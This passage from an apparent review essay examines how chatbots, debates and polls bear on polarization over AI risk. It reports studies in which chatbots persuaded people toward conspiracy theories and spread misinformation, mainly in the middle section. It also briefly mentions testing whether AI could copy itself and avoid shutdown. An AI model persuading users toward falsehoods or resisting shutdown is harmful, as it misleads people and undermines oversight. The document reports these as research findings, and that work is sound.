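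A longer trial in China did change behavior. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports on 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes. Parents in half of the classes had access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% of them had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. Nearly half of the chatbot group had also consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. The chatbot may therefore have worked partly as a reminder to see a doctor, and a leaflet with a reminder might have been as effective.

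These trials provide little evidence about polarization, because HPV vaccination divides American parties less than COVID-19 vaccination does, and neither trial was designed to measure a partisan gap.

### A chatbot with a party

A human speaker's party and opinions usually go together, so it is hard to tell which affects the listener. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) separated them by varying a chatbot's stated party and its policy position independently. In the experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their view. They then talked with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

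Before the conversations, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other party on a 100-point scale. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points relative to the comparison group. It also reduced how far apart they thought the parties were on the issue by 9.6 points. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the two measures by 3.1 and 4.6 points, and the 3.1-point reduction came mainly from participants feeling less warm toward their own party.

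The conversations changed how participants saw the two parties, but participants' own positions became neither more moderate nor more extreme, and there is no sign that the parties' views moved closer together. When 82% of participants answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

The chatbot that supposedly belonged to the participant's party but disagreed with them is the closest match to a Republican who speaks up about climate change, and it did not change participants' positions. That may be because a chatbot, unlike a Republican politician, risks nothing by breaking with its party. The conversations also covered issues like the economy, guns and abortion, where facts may resolve less of the disagreement than they do on climate.

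### Persuasion in any direction

A chatbot does not have to be right to persuade people. Shortly before elections in three countries, including the 2024 American presidential election, researchers had chatbots argue for a candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters toward Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters toward Harris. In a related study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the chatbots' instructions and found that the chatbots that made more factual claims persuaded people more but also gave out the most misinformation.

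Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
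| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not given |

People were no better at resisting false arguments than true ones. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. GPT-5.2 was the exception because it mostly produced arguments against the theory despite being instructed to mislead.

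Defenders of the method can reply that much of its effect comes from accurate facts. Without facts and reasoning, the reduction in belief was about two-thirds smaller. Telling GPT-4o to make only accurate claims reduced its ability to mislead people by a similar share, without making it significantly worse at correcting them. After a second conversation corrected the falsehoods, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

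Requiring a chatbot to be accurate only partly prevents it from misleading people. Even under this requirement, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, because it could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context. The requirement protects people best when the evidence strongly favors one side, as it does on whether humans are warming the planet. On a question that divides experts, a chatbot could argue either side using only true statements, so its operator could still use it to push people in either direction.

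### Asking an AI company's product about AI

Chatbots have mostly persuaded people who had no strong view of whose side the chatbot was on. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party, next to a photo of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with one of that party's politicians. The warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and people argued back more. The reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

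On the dangers of advanced AI, chatbots have a commercial conflict of interest, which people can see without a warning. Users learn little when a company's chatbot tells them the risk is small, because the company profits if they believe it. A chatbot that warned of disaster might be more convincing, because it would be arguing against its maker's interests, as a Republican who warns about climate change argues against the party's usual position. But users might also suspect the company of advertising how powerful its product is.

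Distrust of AI would probably make such a chatbot less effective, but not useless. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that the chatbot lowered belief by 10.7 points even among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average. In those experiments, the chatbot could cite records of past events, such as the moon landing. There are far fewer settled facts about whether people will lose control of future AI systems, so a chatbot discussing that question would depend more on users' trust.

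## Forecasters who argued about AI catastrophe

Even people who study the dangers of AI for a living disagree widely about how large those dangers are. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice recruited specialists and skilled forecasters on different sides of this question and had them argue about it for weeks or months. The first project ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second took place just after GPT-4 came out.

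### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its 169 participants were 89 domain experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. At the end, each mixed team read another team's reasoning.

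The Institute offered cash prizes for accurate forecasts and rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the incentives were weakest on the most important question.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and produce estimates that both groups could accept. It failed to do this for AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every extinction risk, but the difference was much larger for AI. Months of working together changed few minds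 in either group.

Part of the difference may come from who the experts were. About 42% of them had attended meetups for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different sample of experts might have given a lower median. This doesn't make the experts wrong, since people who find a danger credible are more likely to study it.

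Another explanation, offered by some participants and readers, is that the superforecasters never heard the case for concern from someone who could make it well. AI was one topic among many, discussion tailed off over the months, and few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning.

### Eight weeks on one question

The Institute designed its next project to test that explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents must summarize each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with only 22 people. The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff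 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

The Institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

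All the forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant that either humanity went extinct, or for a million years the world had fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
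| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about 5 points, or a fifth, which is more than most climate messages achieve. But nearly all of the movement came from the concerned group. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The concerned group moved mostly for reasons other than the skeptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously since GPT-4, and only one mentioned an argument of the kind skeptics make, about how many species survived the rise of humans. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

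The two sides understood each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the opposing case closely matched what the other group wrote. Skeptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory. The concerned group stressed that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably share human goals, and that competition makes companies careless. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though three in the concerned group were not.

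This is decent evidence that the disagreement doesn't come from ignorance of the other side's arguments, but much weaker evidence that argument can't change minds about AI. The Institute chose the skeptics from people who still gave a figure below 1% in the tournament, so anyone the earlier discussions had persuaded would have been excluded. People who have never thought much about the subject may be easier to move. Scientists who collaborate with their rivals don't often convert either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried such collaboration, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

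The failure to converge also does not show that one side was reasoning badly. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a worried forecaster at 25% both accept a piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic rises to about 1% and the worried forecaster to 77%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, yet the gap between them has tripled, from 25 percentage points to 76. Equally strong evidence against catastrophe would take the worried forecaster down to 3% and nearly close the gap. When people start this far apart, evidence against catastrophe narrows the gap, while evidence for it widens the gap until that evidence is overwhelming.

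### Questions that could settle it

Much of the eight weeks went into searching for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The Institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would think the risk of catastrophe was if that happened.

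One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should shrink the gap only from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

Cruxes are hard to find partly because forecasters shouldn't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. A forecaster who expects to be more worried in 2030 should already be more worried today. Suppose a worried forecaster at 25% and a doubtful one at 1% both think METR has an even chance of finding the dangerous ability. The worried forecaster would go to 30% if METR found it and 20% if it didn't, and the doubtful one would go to 1.6% or 0.4%. The gap between them would be either 28.4 or 19.6 points, an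 average of 24, which is the same as the gap now.

An answer can be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters only if they disagree about what it will be, unless it could reverse which of them is more worried. Suppose the worried forecaster thinks METR is 80% likely to find the ability, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 27% if it does and 17% if it doesn't. The doubtful one thinks the finding is 20% likely, and would put the risk at 3% or 0.5%. The gap stays at 24 points if METR finds the ability and falls to 16.5 if it doesn't. But experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about AI's near future, which leaves few questions of this kind. The skeptics' low estimates are a further limit, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%.

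The concerned participants would have learned most from progress, or the lack of it, in making AI systems share human goals, while the skeptics would have learned most from new lethal technologies and from real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which dominate much public debate about AI, mattered little to either group.

One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted peers is a sign of surprising new evidence, but they admit that deference to one's group could also explain the result.

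### Where the two sides part

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

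The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When the Institute asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%. The agreement over a thousand years should not be given too much weight either, because a longer period and a broader list of disasters give two people more ways to reach similar totals for different reasons.

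Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' forecasts had different starting points. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future. Because the groups disagreed about what counts as evidence, new evidence alone may not resolve their dispute.

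People whose forecasts differ may still agree on policy. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. The collaboration was designed to bring the forecasts closer together, but whether both sides would support the same precautions may matter more. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

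### Facts, forecasts, causes and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) gave a similar account of the disagreement using a very different method. It used language models to analyze what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. The models broke each argument into premises of five types: what is true now, what will happen, what causes what, how a term is defined, and what is desirable. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identified the premises on which each pair conflicted. The table gives the main premise types' shares of the "root" conflicts, which are those that would remain if all the others were settled. Definitions account for the small remainder.

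| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Present facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human survival | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| AI and jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| AI and human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, illustrate the first row. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether society could recover from a failure. In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, people can accept evidence that a chatbot eases loneliness and still dispute whether a bond with one is worth having.

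Koçak and colleagues argue that evidence can shrink disputes over forecasts and research can narrow disputes over causes, while disputes over values need negotiation. They worry that disagreements about AI could become conflicts of identity before any of this happens. If they are right, disagreement over AI risk today is unlike disagreement over climate change in American politics, where people's views depend partly on which political side they belong to.

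The result should be treated with some caution. Podcast guests have reason to present themselves as merely seeing the facts more clearly, and hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that human extinction is acceptable. Koçak and colleagues tried to recover unstated values, but they analyzed the reasons people give, which may not be their actual reasons for holding a view. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but this tested only whether the models extracted the arguments correctly, not how well they sorted the conflicts. The five types also don't include the disagreement about theory and evidence that divided the skeptics from the concerned. Such a disagreement would be classified as a conflict over causes or forecasts, which would make it look easier to settle than it is.

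### How the forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. By 2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that actually occurred:

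| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are nowhere near independent, because one surge in AI progress produced them all. If they were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a little under 4 to 1. More recent forecasts also favor the experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

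The results on the other questions are a reason to doubt that the experts are therefore right about catastrophe. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. People who forecast well in the short run were about as worried about long-run risks as people who forecast badly.

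The speed of AI progress is also only one part of the dispute, and the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected very capable AI this century. The results do undermine the assumption, common among superforecasters in 2022, that AI would change slowly. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

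### The expert panel since 2025

In 2025 the Institute began monthly surveys of a standing panel of experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first results, from 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. Roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, so "the expert view" of AI is an average of very different views.

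These experts have also been too cautious about AI progress. They gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

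The panel's estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates differ by a factor of five, whereas the two medians in the 2023 collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160 even after the debate. The pace of progress can therefore explain only a small part of that disagreement.

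The panel's experts and superforecasters gave similar odds of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The Institute's summary gives forecasts of a global catastrophe only for experts, so it does not show whether the two groups have moved closer on that question, which divided them in 2022.

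The forecasters have moved closer together on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in summer 2025, and again nine months later, to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the averages for people who answered both times.

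| Expected impact of AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further. Nobody had arranged a debate between the two groups. Progress in AI is the obvious cause of the shift, but the Institute publishes each survey's results, so some superforecasters may have followed the experts. The two groups now also expect artificial general intelligence at about the same time, with median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

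The public's average hardly moved, so its distance from the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The public expects less change from AI than the experts do, but is also less hopeful about it. In the same survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters.

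## How divided the American public is over advanced AI

In 2023, Republicans worried about catastrophic risks from AI about as much as Democrats did, but by 2026 liberals were more worried than conservatives. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* describes a 2023 survey of 1,001 registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

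### Gaps on different questions

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on leading American companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Several pollsters surveyed the public over the next few weeks. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) covers a September question on how serious the risks are.

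The table compares these results with earlier ones from 2026, which come from a YouGov (2026) poll in late May, a June poll by the consultancy Narrative Strategies, and a summer survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The gap is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican percentage.

| Percentage who say | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap |
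|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They worry about humans losing control of powerful AI | Narrative Strategies, June | 44 | 40 | 50 | −6 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September | 70 (Harris voters) | – | 60 (Trump voters) | 10 |
| They are concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov, 2026 | 61 (liberals) | – | 44 (conservatives) | 17 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53 | 45 | 29 | 24 |
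| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71 | 59 | 66 | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | about 75 | – | about 50 | about 25 |
| Companies should pause development | Politico, September | 58 (Harris voters) | – | 44 (Trump voters) | 14 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 80 | 61 | 58 | 22 |

Democrats are now more worried than Republicans on most questions, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the wording. When Narrative Strategies let voters choose any number of concerns from a list, Republicans led Democrats in concern by 6 points, which is within sampling error for a poll with about 460 people in each party. The gap in perceived danger is widest in the share of people who call the risks "very serious". But Landymore reports that the 17% of Americans who are "almost certain" AI could wipe everyone out are split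 evenly between Harris and Trump voters.

The partisan gap on climate is at least twice as large as the gap on AI. The parties differed by 52 points in 2015 on whether global warming would happen within their lifetime, and by 49 points in 2017 on whether they worried about it a great deal. The closest AI equivalent to the worry question is YouGov's "very serious" response, with a gap of 24 points. The comparison is rough because these climate polls are about ten years old. But the gap in climate worry was only 14 points in 2000, close to the present gaps on whether AI could end humanity.

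Some poll results are so lopsided that they leave little room for a partisan gap. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of Americans called it important to establish guardrails for AI. If Democrats and Republicans each made up half of the public, the gap could be at most 18 points, with every Democrat and 82% of Republicans agreeing. By the same calculation, the gap could be at most 28 points on requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, which 86% support. For the 73% who are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, the maximum is 54 points, which is too high to rule out a large partisan gap.

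Americans differ over which danger from AI worries them more. Quinnipiac found that 52% worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worry more about AI agents doing harm on their own, which is closer to what researchers mean by losing control of AI. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), however, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

### The same danger, different remedies

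Harris voters in the Politico poll preferred pausing AI development to continuing it by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%, although 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

A rough calculation suggests that beliefs about the danger could account for about half of the 14-point gap between Harris and Trump voters in support for a pause. If everyone who wants a pause also sees at least a moderate risk, then 83% of worried Harris voters want a pause (58 out of 70), compared with 73% of worried Trump voters (44 out of 60). If a campaign raised the share of Trump voters who are worried from 60% to 70%, and 73% of them still wanted a pause, support among Trump voters would rise from 44% to about 51%. The other half of the gap would remain, because worried Trump voters are less likely to think a pause is the right response.

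Competition with China is probably one reason Americans are divided over AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans are split over slowing AI development if the country might fall behind, and that Trump's voters in particular want to keep the lead. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider competing with countries like China and growing the economy highly important. Someone who thinks China would build the same systems anyway can fear AI as much as anyone and still see no point in an American pause. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not change that person's mind about a pause, but a credible agreement with China might.

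Support for caution is much higher when a question doesn't present falling behind as a consequence. Quinnipiac found that 81% rank safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters, including majorities in every group, chose careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A government that relied on only one type of question could be misled about public opinion.

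The parties disagree less about whether to regulate AI at all. In a May poll reported in Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, and about three in four wanted strict regulations or broad principles for companies. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

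### Change between spring and summer

The Annenberg center asked the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026. It interviewed about 1,300 people each time, including 1,241 who took both surveys, so a change in the results is unlikely to come from a difference in who was interviewed.

| Percentage who say | Democrats, spring → summer | Republicans, spring → summer | Gap, spring → summer |
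|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 → 80 | 53 → 58 | 24 → 22 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45 → 41 | 38 → 36 | 7 → 5 |
| They oppose new data centers in their area | 57 → 69 | 39 → 54 | 18 → 15 |

None of the partisan gaps widened in the surveys. Opposition to data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI, rose by almost 12 points overall, with similar increases in both parties. But the margin of error on a change in the gap is roughly 10 points, so the gaps could have widened or narrowed modestly. The surveys also ended two months before the September argument about slowing down AI.

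The way a pollster sorts people into parties can change the measured partisan gap more than four months of news does. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center first published its spring results in May, 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected a negative impact from AI, a gap of 12 points. In August the center published the same answers with people sorted differently, and the gap was 7 points. The re-sorting also lowered the share of independents who wanted more regulation from 72% to 61%.

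### What the 65-point gap measures

The spring survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, had she been president instead of Donald Trump, would have done a better or worse job of "regulating Artificial Intelligence". Among Democrats, 73% said better, compared with 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. That question measures which leader people prefer, not how dangerous they think AI is or how much regulation they want. On whether the government had done too little, the same people differed by 24 points.

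*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) emphasizes that the 65-point partisan gap on AI regulation was the smallest among the eight issues tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But the gap on prescription drug costs was 66 points, so AI regulation is not unusual on this measure, and 65 points is still a very large gap. When a question names two rival politicians, most partisans choose their own.

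### Could the parties divide?

On climate, party leaders split before the public did, so Trump's position on AI is the most serious warning sign that the public could split too. He opposes slowing development because China might gain an advantage, and he has dismissed warnings about human extinction. Some Republicans may be following him. In YouGov's late May poll, 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about half in AP-NORC's September poll. The difference is too large to be sampling error, but it could reflect the pollsters' different panels and wording, and no single pollster has recorded such a drop.

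Other evidence points the other way. The ideological gap in concern about extinction has widened since 2023 because liberals' views shifted, while conservatives' concern hardly changed. Half of Republicans still say AI is moving too fast, despite Trump's opposition to a slowdown. The best-known people asking for a slowdown are AI company executives rather than Democratic politicians, whose endorsements of climate science seem to have put Republicans off. But Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, however, about half of respondents thought the executives' warnings were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing.

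Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle it better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped.

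Loosely held opinions are easier for leaders to change, and few people treat AI as a voting issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten ranked AI that highly.

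Views on regulation may already depend on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. Democrats who say the government has done too little may partly be criticizing President Trump. If so, the 22-point gap on regulation overstates the disagreement about AI itself and could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

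Economic worries give politicians another way to divide voters over AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Sophie Borwein and four colleagues asked roughly 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada who would win and lose from AI. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, they found four groups. One group expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while another expected companies to replace workers to save money. People who felt threatened preferred policies that would delay or stop job losses, and optimists preferred help with retraining. These beliefs lined up with people's existing political preferences, so Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit them.

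The study is about jobs and prices, though, and has little on catastrophe. The parties' views on jobs also overlap. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to harm employment. A Republican politician who promised that AI would be good for workers would be contradicting what half of the party's own voters expect.

Data centers have become a prominent issue in major races, according to Ortutay and Sanders, but so far opinion on them has not split cleanly along party lines. By summer most Republicans opposed building one nearby, even though Trump wants AI to develop quickly. People can see a local data center and may fear higher electricity bills, so they need a politician's opinion less than they do on climate science or future AI systems.

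### AI scientists and climate scientists

In a paper published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2025, Dror Walter and colleagues compared how a nationally representative sample of Americans rated scientists in different fields on credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefits to society. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, people rated AI scientists worse than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. The ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, so unfamiliarity with AI is probably not the main reason they were low. But views of AI scientists were less polarized than views of climate scientists or of science in general. Walter concluded that AI had not been politicized in the United States,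 "at least not yet."

The result predates the arguments of 2026, and it concerns views of scientists rather than of the size of the risk. Distrust may also work differently in the two fields. People who distrust climate scientists tend to doubt that climate change is dangerous, but people who think AI scientists are reckless have a reason to fear AI more. Raising trust in AI researchers could therefore reduce concern about AI, unless the researchers used that trust to warn people.

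### Users, age groups and experts

Other divides are as wide as the one between the parties, or wider. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That 25-point gap is five times the partisan gap on the same question, though heavy users may use AI because they already liked it. The two groups were much closer on regulation, where 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little. In an older YouGov poll, frequent users were the more worried group, with 63% at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used AI tools. Younger adults were more pessimistic than older ones in the Annenberg survey, where 47% of those under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of those 65 or older.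 In the forecasting panel's survey, experts were more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the country, by about 15 points.

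## Whether these methods could work on AI risk

Researchers designed most of these methods for a public that had already split over climate change. Americans have split much less over advanced AI, so the gap to close is smaller, and a message that moves one party more than the other could easily open a new one. Each method also depended on features of its subject, and advanced AI has only some of them. Consensus messages, for example, need scientists who nearly all agree, and chatbots did best when they had plenty of settled facts to cite.

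### How far AI researchers agree

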